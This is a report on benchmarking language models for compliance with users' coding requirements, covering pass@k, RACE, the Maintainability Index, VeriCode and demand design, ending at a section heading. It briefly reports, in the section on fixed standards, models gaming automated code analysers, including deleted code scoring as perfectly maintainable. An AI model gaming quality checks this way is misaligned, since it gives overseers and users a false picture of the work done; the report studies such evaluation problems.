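# Measuring whether language models write code to a user's stated requirements

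## What it means for code to meet a stated demand

When users ask a language model to write a program, they describe in plain English what it should compute. They often also state requirements for how the code should read or perform, such as keeping lines short, commenting every step, or using no more memory than the device has. This report calls each of these additional requirements a *demand*, though papers on the subject also use constraint, instruction or requirement. *Compliance* means that the code meets the demand, and *correctness* means that it computes the right results. A program can have either without the other, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model does what users ask has to measure them separately.

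### Two correct programs for one task

Take a list of numbers and a target, and find two numbers in the list that add up to the target. For the list 10, 5, 15, 7 and the target 12, the answer is 5 and 7. The obvious program tries every pair:

```python
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target:
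                return numbers[i], numbers[j]
    return None
```

The other program goes through the list once and stores the numbers it has passed in a hash set. Python works out from each number's value where in the set to store it, so it can later look in that one place instead of searching the whole collection. At each new number, the program looks for the one that would complete the sum:

```python
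def find_pair(numbers, target):
    seen = set()
    for number in numbers:
        if target - number in seen:
            return target - number, number
        seen.add(number)
    return None
```

On a list of 10,000 numbers with no matching pair, the nested loops make 49,995,000 comparisons and the hash-set version makes 10,000 lookups. *Time complexity* describes how running time grows with input size. The programming site Baeldung, which covers this same task, gives the nested loops as O(n²), so doubling the length of the list makes them take about four times as long. It gives the hash-set version as O(n), or linear, so doubling the length makes it take about twice as long. *Space complexity* describes how memory use grows with input size. The nested loops need only a couple of counters however long the list is, which is O(1), or constant. The set may hold nearly every number in the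 list, which is O(n).

The program above takes linear time only if looking something up in a set takes constant time. According to the Python documentation's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types*, it does on average, but in the worst case, when every item hashes to the same value, a lookup takes time proportional to the size of the set. Looking something up in a list always takes time proportional to the size of the list, so a program that kept `seen` as a list would look almost identical but take quadratic time.

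Now suppose three people ask for this function. The first runs a service that receives lists of several million numbers, and demands linear time. The hash set meets that demand. The second is programming a sensor with a few kilobytes of free memory, and demands constant extra memory and a list left in its original order. The nested loops meet both demands. Baeldung's third method, which sorts the list in place and then works inward from both ends, takes O(n log n) time and constant space, so it would be better if the order didn't matter. The third person teaches beginners who have met loops but not sets, and demands nothing beyond loops and lists, with a comment on every line. The nested loops come closer to this than the hash set does, but as printed they also fail because they have no comments.

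### How an evaluator checks the code

A *unit test* runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the nested loops return 1 and 4, while the hash-set version returns 2 and 3. Both answers are right, so the test has to accept any valid pair.

The usual score built on unit tests is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. It is one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by generating n attempts per problem, counting the c that passed, and averaging over problems:

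$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n. If a model writes the pair-finding function 200 times and 150 versions pass, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.75, regardless of how many of the 150 use nested loops and how many use hash sets.

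Checking a demand takes other tools. A *linter* checks source code against style and error rules. Pylint, a common Python linter, analyses code without running it and can flag that neither version above has a docstring, the short text at the head of a function that describes what it does. If no linter rule fits the demand, an evaluator can use the program's *syntax tree*, a structured form of its code. Python's `ast` module turns source code into a tree of objects that another program can inspect. The tree for the nested version has one `for` object inside another, so a few lines of code can test a demand for no nested loops. A program like that, which returns pass or fail for one demand on one piece of code, is a *verifier*.

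The comments the teacher asked for are harder to check. A verifier can confirm that every line has one, but it can't determine whether the comment beside the inner loop merely repeats that `j` starts at `i + 1` or explains that this stops a number from pairing with itself. For such demands, evaluators use a *judge*, a language model that reads the code and decides whether it complies. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), which presents a dataset of code that a language model graded against coding preferences, argues for judges because static analysis enforces rules but can't interpret language, while a judge can assess whether comments add meaning or variable names help a reader.

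### Scoring code alone and scoring it against a demand

A *fixed standard* is a measure of quality that an evaluator applies identically whatever the user asked for. It depends only on the code, so we can write it as *s*(code). Compliance also depends on the demand, so we write it as *s*(code, demand), which is 1 when the code meets the demand and 0 when it doesn't. Against the demand for linear time, the hash set scores 1 and the nested loops score 0. Against the demand for constant extra memory, the same programs' scores are reversed. Speed and memory use are *demand-dependent*, meaning that which end of the scale is better depends on what the user wants. Correctness is not demand-dependent, because a wrong pair is wrong for the service, the sensor and the teacher.

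Fixed standards remain in use. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) measures maintainability, security, robustness, efficiency and resource usage, and combines them in one weighted sum. Its resource term is the reference program's memory use divided by the generated program's, capped at 1. If the reference for the pair-finding task used nested loops, a solution with a hash set would lose points on that term, even if the user had asked for speed regardless of memory use.

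Demands are harder to separate from the task itself than the notation suggests. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) defines a constraint as an explicit developer requirement on how code should be written or behave. Some of its examples, such as commenting each function and running in O(n log n) time, are demands in the present sense. Others, such as rounding the final output to two decimal places and excluding any combination that contains the number 7, change what the program computes, so an ordinary unit test could check them. A compliance score that mixes the two kinds partly measures correctness.

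With the two verdicts apart, there are four possible outcomes. For the demand that the function run in linear time, small changes to the programs above produce all of them:

| | Meets the demand | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The hash-set version | The nested loops |
| **Incorrect** | The hash-set version with `seen.add(number)` moved above the `if` | The nested loops with `j` starting at `i` |

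Both incorrect programs let a number pair with itself. Given the list 3, 5 and the target 6, each returns 3 and 3. Unit tests reject them only if some test includes a number that is half the target, and a small set of tests may well not include one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured the effect of limited testing by adding tests to HumanEval, a standard collection of programming problems. Scores fell for nearly every model, by up to 19.3% with one attempt per problem and 28.9% with a hundred. In all these results, "correct" means only that a program passed the tests it was given.

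The top right cell contains the cases that correctness scores miss. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a Fibonacci function that uses a `for` loop. A recursive version passes the same unit tests as a looping one but doesn't do what the user asked.

### Where the idea came from

Before adopting unit tests, evaluators mostly compared the text of generated code with a reference solution, either exactly or by a similarity measure such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Chen and colleagues objected that such a comparison can't account for the many ways to write a program that does the same thing. In the pair-finding task, for example, if the hash-set version is the reference, the broken copy with one line out of place matches it far better than the nested loops do. Chen and colleagues found that in real output, programs that gave wrong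 answers often had higher BLEU scores than programs that worked. They released HumanEval as the alternative, with 164 hand-written problems and an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

The field followed them, and code benchmarks came to measure little besides correctness. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes pass@k as a principal metric and lists what such measures leave out, including readability, maintainability, efficiency and consistent style. *COMPASS* (2025) notes that a brute-force O(n³) program counts the same as an optimal O(n log n) one as long as both pass. The same tests also shape how models are trained. Zhong and colleagues point out that passing unit tests is a dominant reward signal in reinforcement learning, so training pushes models toward the same incomplete notion of good code.

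Early in 2024, *NoFunEval* tested 27 models on requirements such as efficiency, security and maintainability, arguing that developers care how a program does its work as well as whether it works. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correctness*, called every dimension of quality other than correctness "demand-dependent", meaning that it depends on what the user wants, and concluded that no uniform standard could determine which code was better. Their benchmark, RACE, therefore states the demand in the prompt. One template asks the model to solve a problem and "use camel case for both function names and variable names" (`findPair` where Python convention would have `find_pair`). Another gives the same problem and asks for the conventional style.

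RACE is named for its four dimensions: readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. Its problems come from existing collections. HumanEval+ (HumanEval with added tests) and MBPP+ have short exercises, ClassEval has tasks that require writing whole classes, and LeetCode has competition problems.

| Dimension | Factor | What the prompt asks for | Source | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correctness | A solution, with no demand | HumanEval+, MBPP+, ClassEval, LeetCode | 923 |
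| Readability | Naming | Camel case or snake case, for functions, variables or both | HumanEval+ | 984 |
| Readability | Length | Limits on characters per line and lines per function | HumanEval+ | 492 |
| Readability | Comments | A docstring per function, or a comment per line | HumanEval+ | 328 |
| Maintainability | Maintainability Index | "Good maintainability" | ClassEval | 100 |
| Maintainability | Modularity | One, two or three functions | LeetCode | 540 |
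| Efficiency | Time and space complexity | A named complexity for time, memory or both | LeetCode | 101 |

The benchmark is narrower than its case counts suggest. Its 984 naming cases are 164 short exercises, each paired with six different demands, and the length and comment cases reuse the same exercises. Together, these readability cases make up 1,804 of the 2,545 cases that carry a demand, while speed and memory account for 101. The Maintainability Index also fits poorly with the other measures, because it is a fixed formula that gives a piece of code the same value whoever asked for it.

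Zheng and colleagues tested 28 models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. All date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer ones. For the style demands, they report the share of programs that were correct, the share that complied and the share that did both, which is enough to calculate all four cells. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to use camel case throughout, 73.2% of its programs were correct, 42.7% complied and 34.1% did both. Across 164 problems, that is 56 programs that were correct and compliant, 64 that were only correct, 14 that were only compliant and 30 that were neither. A test of correctness alone would have passed 120 programs, more than half of which did not comply.

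Later benchmarks have kept the two verdicts separate while moving to larger tasks. By 2026 they often tested coding agents, which are models that read and edit a whole software project over many steps. *Harness-IF* (2026) assembles 642 separate demands for such agents and labels each by whether it goes with or against what the model would do unasked. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) gives an agent its demands over several turns of conversation. Scripts check the objective demands, such as an exact value, and a second agent inspects the project to judge the rest. At the end of the conversation, the second agent also uses a separate checklist to judge whether the software works.

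## Why one quality score cannot serve every user

A score that depends only on the code is the same whoever asked for the program, so it cannot match the preferences of users who want different things. Suppose programs P and Q both do a task correctly, but user A has good reason to prefer P and user B has good reason to prefer Q. Scoring P higher contradicts B's preference, scoring Q higher contradicts A's, and scoring them equally contradicts both.

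A score that depends only on the code puts P and Q in the same order for every user. This remains true if someone adds terms, changes the weights, or replaces the formula with a language model trained on thousands of developers' ratings. Averaged ratings would show which program more people prefer, which is useful, but the score would still be wrong for users who prefer the other. The solution is to make the score depend on the user's demand as well as the code.

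This argument holds only if users have good reasons for ranking P and Q differently. If B prefers Q only because of a misunderstanding, a score that puts P first may be right.

### Where users disagree

Naming is the clearest example. Two copies of a program might differ only in whether a function is named `findPair` or `find_pair`. A user adding to a project written in camel case would want `findPair`, while one following Python's usual convention would want `find_pair`. A naming style is valuable mostly when it matches the surrounding code, and a score of the new function alone does not measure that match. The stakes are low, however, and Zheng and colleagues concede that formatting tools could meet a few of RACE's readability requirements.

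How much commenting is useful depends on who reads the code. Zheng and colleagues include requirements to comment every line because this clarifies the implementation for novices, and requirements to describe each function because this explains what the function does and how to use it. An experienced developer who knows the language gains little from a comment on every assignment and has to update those comments when the code changes.

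Some users may want a program written as one function, which keeps it compact, while others may want several, which makes its parts easier to reuse. Most developers would probably want a long program split, so preferences are more likely to differ for short ones. A fixed standard favors one choice even for short programs. *COMPASS*, which scores models on programming-contest problems, measures quality with CodeScene, a commercial code-analysis platform that flags any function containing several chunks of nested logic. CodeScene flagged between 66% and 75% of each model's solutions for this. A solution written as one function could therefore score lower even when the user wanted it that way.

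Speed against memory is the most consequential of the four. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. In the pair-finding example, the hash-set version is faster and the nested loops use less memory, so neither dominates. To rank them with a single number, someone has to decide how much time a unit of memory is worth. Call that price *w*, and let a program's cost be *T* + *wM*, where *T* is its running time and *M* is its memory use. The hash set is cheaper when

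$$w < \frac{T_{\text{loops}} - T_{\text{set}}}{M_{\text{set}} - M_{\text{loops}}}$$

and the nested loops are cheaper when *w* is larger. On a given machine and input, the programs determine everything on the right-hand side, but *w* comes from the user. It is close to zero on a server with memory to spare, and effectively infinite on a sensor that would run out.

The argument does not apply to a program that another program dominates. The variant of the hash-set program that keeps its numbers in a list takes quadratic time, like the nested loops, but needs more memory, so the loops dominate it as inputs grow. Nobody who cares only about speed and memory has a reason to prefer the list version, so a fixed standard can safely rank it last.

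### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index is the best-known attempt to express a general quality of code as one number. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, traces it to work that Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister presented in 1992. They had engineers rate the maintainability of several Hewlett-Packard systems from 1 to 100. The systems were written in C and Pascal and ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 lines. They then calculated 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings.

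Zheng and colleagues use a version that adds up a raw total *R* and then rescales it, so that 171 becomes 100 and anything below zero becomes 0:

$$R = 171 - 16.2\ln L - 0.23G - 5.2\ln V + 50\sin\left(\sqrt{2.4C}\right), \qquad MI = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100R}{171}\right)$$

- *V* is the Halstead volume, a measure of how much there is to read. It equals *N* log₂ *η*, where *N* counts all the operators (such as `+`) and operands (such as names and numbers) in the code, and *η* counts the distinct ones.
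- *G* is the cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decisions in the code plus one. Each `if` or `for` counts as a decision.
- *L* is the number of source lines.
- *C* is the percentage of lines that are comments.

Higher scores are supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. The formula mostly measures size. With the other terms held fixed, doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 6.6 points, while an extra decision lowers it by 0.13, so about 49 extra decisions have the same effect as doubling the lines. Van Deursen objects that volume and complexity also rise with the number of lines, in which case a plain line count would be simpler. He adds that toolmakers kept the 1994 coefficients without recalibrating them for modern languages.

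Comments affect the score only through the last term. For example, a program with a volume of 100, a complexity of 4 and 10 source lines scores 63.6 without comments. If comments make up 20% of its lines and *C* is the fraction 0.2, the last term adds 18.7 points, even if the comments are useless, and the score becomes 82.3.

But the formula doesn't settle what unit *C* is in, and tools differ. rust-code-analysis, a code-metrics library, divides comment lines by source lines and so gets a fraction. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of a Python tool whose formula is identical to the one in RACE, specifies that the percentage is converted to radians, as if it were an angle in degrees. kimun, another metrics tool, follows Radon in this, while big-code-analysis uses the plain number from 0 to 100. Putting each unit into RACE's formula gives these results:

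| Unit of *C* | Points added by 10% comments | Points added by 20% comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction (0.1 or 0.2) | 13.8 | 18.7 |
| Radians (0.175 or 0.349) | 17.6 | 23.2 |
| Plain number (10 or 20) | −28.7 | 17.6 |

In the last row, the sine rises and falls, so adding a few comments lowers the score and adding a few more raises it again. If Zheng and colleagues used Radon to calculate the index, the row for radians applies. By default, Radon also counts multi-line strings, such as docstrings, as comments in this calculation.

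If a user asks for code without comments and gets it, that code scores 19 or 23 points lower on the maintainability index than the same program with 20% comments. The two versions would score the same in Microsoft's Visual Studio, whose formula has no comment term. Users disagree about whether comments should count toward maintainability, but each tool applies one answer to all of them. Radon's documentation calls the index "very experimental" and advises taking it less seriously than the tool's other metrics.

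The effect is large in real output too. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran Radon and two other analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for contest-style problems. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The following averages cover only programs that solved easy problems correctly.

| Model | Maintainability Index | Source lines | Complexity | Comment lines |
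|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 64.9 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 0.02 |
| o3 (high) | 82.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 11.9 |

The programs are nearly the same length and complexity, so comments probably explain most of the 17-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. An expert who finds comments distracting might well rank DeepSeek-R1's programs first. A beginner might prefer Gemini's, which have almost one comment for every source line, but they score about the same as o3's on the index.

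### How the index ranked models

Of the 28 models tested on RACE's 100 ClassEval tasks, CodeLlama-34B-Python, an open model from 2023, had the highest average index (85.3), and OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, had the lowest (64.4). Their positions were reversed on correctness, measured over all of RACE's sources, where o1-mini came first with 70.1 and CodeLlama-34B-Python came last with 19.2.

These two extreme models make the pattern look stronger. Across all 28 models, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.45 between the index and correctness, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Without these two, the correlation is about −0.2.

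Zheng and colleagues don't state whether the index included code that didn't work. On the ClassEval tasks, only 2% of CodeLlama-34B-Python's classes passed their tests, against 25% of o1-mini's. If failing code had scored zero, CodeLlama's average could not have exceeded 2, so the 85.3 is an average either over about a hundred classes, nearly all of them broken, or over the two that worked. The results file for RACE on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, does show that the index entered the benchmark's totals without any discount for failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 32% of the class tasks, and its maintainability score is the mean of its index, 75.3, and its modularity score, 59.8.

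I would guess (from the description of the metric as applying to "the generated code") that the broken classes were in.

Broken code can look maintainable. Huang and colleagues point out that failed programs may seem short and simple because they leave out operations or branches that the task requires. This formula rewards shortness more than anything else, and the score approaches 100 as *V* and *L* approach 1. Zheng and colleagues tried to guard against size effects by comparing models only on the same tasks, but even on the same task, an unfinished class is shorter than a finished one.

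Almost everyone would prefer a class that works, so in the reversal the index gives the wrong order even though users agree. A better formula could fix that, but no formula could suit both users A and B, who disagree about comments. The high index also distorted RACE's overall score. It has a weight of only one eighth but supplied 10.7 of CodeLlama-34B-Python's 23.6 points.

### Why correlated scores are not a common standard

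A single score could stand in for the others if models that do well on one quality also do well on the rest. Zheng and colleagues found that, across their 28 models, most correlations between readability and the other factors exceeded 0.8, and those between readability and correctness exceeded 0.85. They concluded that readability is a critical indicator of overall code quality.

Much of that agreement comes from the way they scored it. The scores they correlated count a program only if it is correct as well as compliant, so a model that gets 30% of programs right can't score above 30% on any demand, however obedient it is. Compliance alone follows correctness much less closely. When Zheng and colleagues asked for camel case throughout, Llama3-8B complied in 88.4% of its programs and got 49.4% right, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B complied in 17.1% and got 81.1% right. *COMPASS*, which scores quality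 separately from correctness, found a correlation of only 0.089 between them, and 0.022 between quality and efficiency. (Its quality measure is CodeScene's rating rather than compliance, so the comparison is loose.)

Scores on different demands may still reflect some common ability after correctness is taken out, since a model that understands instructions well should do better on many kinds of demand. But that would be an ability to write in whichever style the user names. RACE's naming score averages over demands for camel case and snake case on the same problems. A model does well on it by writing `findPair` for one user and `find_pair` for another, so a high score gives no reason to prefer either program.

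### What fixed standards are good for

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, makes the best case for measuring quality without a stated requirement. Benchmarks such as RACE put the requirement in the prompt, so they measure whether a model follows instructions and reveal little about the code it writes by default. Users often state no requirement, and a compliance test would miss a model that always writes readable code when asked but writes unreadable code otherwise.

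Some qualities also suit almost everyone. Few people want code that an attacker can exploit, but many wouldn't think to ask for secure code. Kadam cites SusVibes, a benchmark of coding agents on real software projects, where 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. A fixed security standard catches insecure code whether or not the user mentioned security.

Uniform measures also allow comparisons across models and over time. Kadam tested thirteen current models in 2026 and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. These results are more encouraging than RACE's index results for models from 2023 and 2024, though the two used different measures.

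Comparisons with people have the same limitation. *COMPASS* uses 50 problems from contests held by Codility, a company that runs programming assessments, and has records of 393,150 human submissions. On correctness and efficiency combined, it places three models from 2025 at about the following percentiles of human performance on average: o4-mini-high at the 98th, Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 96th and Claude Opus 4 at the 77th. The percentiles are rough because the calculation assumes a bell curve and the human scores are skewed. They also exclude quality, because *COMPASS* had no human scores for it. A fixed standard suits a contest because every entrant must meet the same time limits.

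When an evaluator merges the measures into one score, the ranking of models can depend on how the measures are weighted. *COMPASS* also reports the plain average of correctness, efficiency and quality, on which o4-mini-high leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 92.3 to 90.4. A user whose inputs are so small that speed doesn't matter could average only correctness and quality, which puts Gemini ahead by 93.5 to 92.4. Kadam keeps correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separate throughout the review, and Huang and colleagues report a profile of separate measurements and warn against collapsing it into one score. A user can apply their own weights to a profile, but no weighting will help someone who wants camel case if the profile counts every camel-case name as a fault.

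A single score also becomes less trustworthy once someone optimises for it. Kadam found cases of models gaming automated analysers, including one in which deleted code scored as perfectly maintainable. General requests for quality are also unreliable. In Kadam's own experiments with one attempt per task, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues the analyser reported for every model, and barely changed complexity or the ratings from language-model judges. A request for "good maintainability" doesn't specify whether the user wants more comments, shorter functions or fewer branches, so an evaluator has to choose for them.

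## Choosing and writing demands that can be tested

The same model can score well or badly on compliance depending on which demands the evaluator picks. Building a set of demands takes seven steps: collect candidates, limit each to a single requirement, set its parameters, match it to tasks where it applies, remove conflicts between demands, confirm that a correct program can meet each one, and pilot them on a model. The fullest published example is VeriCode, the set of 30 Python demands used in the SWE-IF benchmark. Zhong and colleagues, who first called the benchmark Vibe Checker, presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

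### Collecting candidates

Zhong and colleagues started with rules from Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules drawn from popular checking tools. Each rule comes with a working check, which saves effort, and Ruff checks 27 of the 30 final demands. Because Ruff checks only code, they added demands about documentation outside it, such as an explanation after the program. They then removed rules that matter only in niche situations, and where rules overlapped they kept the broader one. *CodeIF-Bench* (2025) also starts with what can be checked, but it uses test cases to validate its nine types of instruction.

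Starting from tools risks filling the set with demands that users rarely make. For example, VeriCode includes a demand to write `OSError` instead of older aliases such as `IOError`. This is easy to check, but probably few users would think to ask for it.

Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *CodeAlignBench*, asked developers instead. They recruited 30 developers with 3 to 16 years of experience, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript. They showed each developer pairs of correct solutions that seven language models had written for programming-contest problems, and asked which one the developer preferred. Developers had no guidance on what to look for and were allowed to say they had no preference. Those who made a choice then wrote the instructions they would give to improve the other program. The researchers repeated five of the tasks and discarded the answers of developers whose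 choices were inconsistent.

Three of the researchers sorted a sample of the instructions into categories by hand, and a language model sorted the rest. Human reviewers then removed instructions that were ambiguous, contradictory or too specific. For example, an instruction to rename `get_y` to `get_height` suits only one program, unlike "use more descriptive names". Of the 228 instructions that remained, 32 were cosmetic (names, comments and formatting) and 89 were semantic (algorithms, performance and correctness). The rest were structural, such as using a dictionary or avoiding nested functions. The paper gives both 104 and 114 for this group, and neither figure brings the total to 228.

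Some of these instructions call for opposite changes. One is to add comments to complex logic and another is to remove unnecessary comments, although a careful programmer could do both. The catalogue also has gaps, because developers were comparing two short contest solutions and had little reason to mention a team's naming rules or a device's memory limit.

A taxonomy can reveal gaps like these. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) presents MultiCodeIF, whose taxonomy combines earlier lists of constraints with patterns from real ChatGPT prompts. The taxonomy has nine categories, divided into 27 types. Six categories (interface, environment, data structure, algorithm, coding style and code quality) appear to be explicit, meaning that the user states the requirement. In the three implicit categories, the model has to infer the requirement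 from the setting where people will use the code, the surrounding code, or an example to imitate. VeriCode, by comparison, has five categories (style, logic, documentation, error handling and libraries) and none for algorithms or data structures.

Some constraints in MultiCodeIF, like some in *CIFE*, change what the program computes. For example, one requires the program to return a non-negative integer. An evaluator should move these constraints into the task description and check them with unit tests.

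### Making each demand atomic

An atomic demand states one requirement, so a failure shows which requirement the code broke. RACE's length demands are not atomic. One of them limits each line to fewer than 60 characters and each function to fewer than 20 lines. If a program fails, the verdict doesn't show which limit it broke, and a model that keeps its functions short gets no credit for that when its lines are too long.

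VeriCode has a similar problem because Zhong and colleagues preferred broad rules to narrow ones. Its docstring demand specifies a convention, such as Google's, and the verifier applies all of Ruff's docstring rules, which cover structure, placement and formatting. A program with a clear docstring on every function fails if one is badly formatted. This may partly explain why models complied less with documentation demands than with any other category on SWE-IF's real-world tasks.

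An evaluator can quickly find a compound demand by trying to write a program that meets one part of it but not the rest. If that is possible, the evaluator should split the demand, or at least record a verdict for each part.

### Replacing vague words

An atomic demand can still be too vague to test. Two of the demands below come from Zheng and colleagues' prompts for RACE, and the one about if-else chains comes from CodeAlignBench.

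| Original wording | What it leaves open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| "add the necessary docstring for each function" | Whether some functions need none, and whether one word is enough | Begin every function, including helper functions, with a docstring of at least five words. |
| "add comments for each line in each function" | Whether `else:` or the rest of a long statement counts as a line, and where the comment goes | Inside every function, put a comment at the end of each statement's first line or on the line above. Docstrings and lines with only `else:`, `try:` or `finally:` need none. |
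| "Reduce the length of if-else chains." | How short is short enough, and which chains, if no code exists yet | Use at most two `elif` branches after any `if`. |

The testable versions leave out part of the original demands, since a program can meet the demand for comments with useless ones. An evaluator who cares about what they leave out can add a separate demand for a judge to check, such as that comments explain why each step is needed.

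Vague wording makes scores hard to interpret, though. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a comment on each line, GPT-4o-mini complied in 95.1% of its programs and GPT-4o in 76.8%. On docstrings, the two models scored 98.8% and 98.2%. GPT-4o may have followed the comment instruction less reliably, or it may have interpreted "each line" as "each step" and skipped lines that needed no explanation. The percentages can't show which happened, but reading a sample of the failures could.

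MultiCodeIF shows the problem on a larger scale. Its code quality category contains demands such as meeting "code readability requirements", which GPT-4-Turbo judges. Six models from 2025 or earlier, all since replaced, met these demands 33.0% of the time on average, the lowest of any category. The average was 73.6% for the environment category, which contains demands such as using the pandas library. Vagueness explains the low scores better than implicitness does. The paper's abstract reports over 70% for explicit constraints and below 40% for "implicit or abstract" ones, but the three implicit categories average 61% and the six explicit ones 52%. Vagueness could also affect the judge, which may have applied a stricter standard of readability than the models did.

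Words like "reduce" and "more" cause a further problem, because they only make sense when there is already some code to compare with. Mehralian and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 in two settings. In one, the model received the instruction together with the problem. In the other, it received the problem, an existing solution and the instruction to change it. These are some of the results for Python, with margins of error of 4 to 6 percentage points:

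| Model | Instruction given with the problem | Instruction given after the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 62% |

All ten models in all three languages complied more often when they had existing code to change. The median gains were 18 percentage points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. Mehralian and colleagues suggest that the existing code provides useful context, or that a single instruction is easier to follow than a problem and an instruction together.

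The wording probably contributed too. It is unclear what would count as shortening if-else chains in a program that hasn't been written yet. The checks also differed, because the verifier or judge could compare the old and new code in one setting but had only the new code in the other. Compliance depended on the type of instruction as well. With the instruction given up front, GPT-5 followed 90% of structural instructions in Python but only 55% of cosmetic ones, which include vague requests such as "use concise variable naming".

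### Setting the parameters

Many demands contain a number or an option that the evaluator has to choose. VeriCode stores these as parameters, so the same demand can limit lines to 79 characters for one task and 88 for another. Zhong and colleagues estimate that this turns their 30 demands into hundreds. They had Claude 4 Opus choose values that were achievable but challenging for each task, and a program replaced the invalid values, under 1% of the total, with defaults.

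Deciding how strict a demand should be is harder. VeriCode limits the number of branches per function, counting each `if` or `for` as a branch. Its default limit is 2, with 2 to 4 recommended, while Ruff's default is 12. In the pair-finding task, the nested loops have three branches and the hash-set version has two. A limit of 12 would allow both programs, but a limit of 2 would force a user who wanted the nested loops to split the function or switch to another method. A limit is too loose if it never changes what the model writes, and too tight if a demand about style determines the algorithm.

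The prompt and the verifier also have to agree on whether a limit includes the stated number. Zheng and colleagues describe RACE's maximum line length as 79 characters, following Python's style guide, but their prompt asks for lines of "less than 79 characters". A line of exactly 79 characters therefore fits the description but violates the prompt. VeriCode's wording, "no longer than", avoids this problem.

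A looser limit should be easier to meet, so a drop in compliance is a warning sign. When RACE limited lines to under 70 characters and functions to under 30 lines, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's programs complied. With limits of 79 and 40, 87.8% did. Four other models also did worse with the looser limits, some only slightly. Qwen2.5-72B may have written closer to the looser limits and overshot them, or the check may have rejected lines of exactly 79 characters. An evaluator who sees such a drop in a pilot should look for the cause before running the full test.

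### Matching demands to tasks

A demand to avoid recursion is pointless if nobody would solve the task recursively. Mehralian and colleagues therefore write a function for each instruction that checks whether it applies to a given piece of code. Zhong and colleagues choose demands from the task alone. They shuffle the 30 demands for each task and have Claude 4 Opus go through the list once, keeping a demand if it is relevant and doesn't contradict any already kept. Each task ends up with five demands. They did this for 1,140 practical programming tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

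When a demand is poorly matched to a task, a program can pass without containing any code the demand applies to. Most of VeriCode's verifiers pass a program when Ruff finds no violation, so a program that never mentions an exception meets the demand to use `OSError` instead of its aliases. Seven leading models met SWE-IF's error-handling demands more than 96% of the time on the practical tasks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models reliably follow constraints that affect a specific, visible piece of code. They may be right, but some of those passes could come from programs with no code that the demand applied to.

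Two members of the team reviewed 500 of the selected demands and found all of them relevant and free of conflicts. Relevant demands can still produce empty passes. The `OSError` demand is relevant to a task that reads a file, but a program that reads the file without catching or raising any exception passes automatically. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by counting the programs that contain the feature a demand applies to, and can report compliance for those programs separately.

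### Removing conflicts

Demands that directly contradict each other, such as using Google-style docstrings and using no docstrings, are easy to spot, more so than demands that conflict with the prompt or the unit tests.

HumanEval's original prompts include a function template, which gives the function's name, its inputs and a docstring describing the task. Suppose a template begins `def find_pair(numbers, target):` and the user demands camel case. The model must either break the demand by keeping the name or ignore the template by changing it to `findPair`, in which case its program fails any test that calls `find_pair`. Either result is weak evidence of whether the model follows instructions. The template would also make a demand for a docstring too easy to meet, because the model could copy the one it was given.

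Zheng and colleagues extracted the task description from each HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problem and left out the template. They say that changing the prompts also reduces the advantage of a model that saw the original problems in training. But the tests now have to find the function under whatever name the model gives it.

One of VeriCode's demands can conflict with unit tests. It requires programs to handle files with `pathlib`, a newer Python library, instead of functions such as `open()`. Some tests replace `open()` with a stand-in so that the program can run without a real file. A program that uses `pathlib` bypasses the stand-in, looks for a file that doesn't exist and crashes, so it fails the test even though it did what the user asked. Zhong and colleagues note the problem and advise against using the demand for code that calls `open()`. In the results, a conflict like this appears as lower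 correctness among programs that comply than among those that don't.

Checking demands in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a task needs four statements, and the user wants a single function, at most five lines per function, and a comment on its own line above every statement. A program can meet any two of these demands but not all three, because one function with four statements and four comments takes at least nine lines, including the line that names it.

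### Confirming that a correct program can comply

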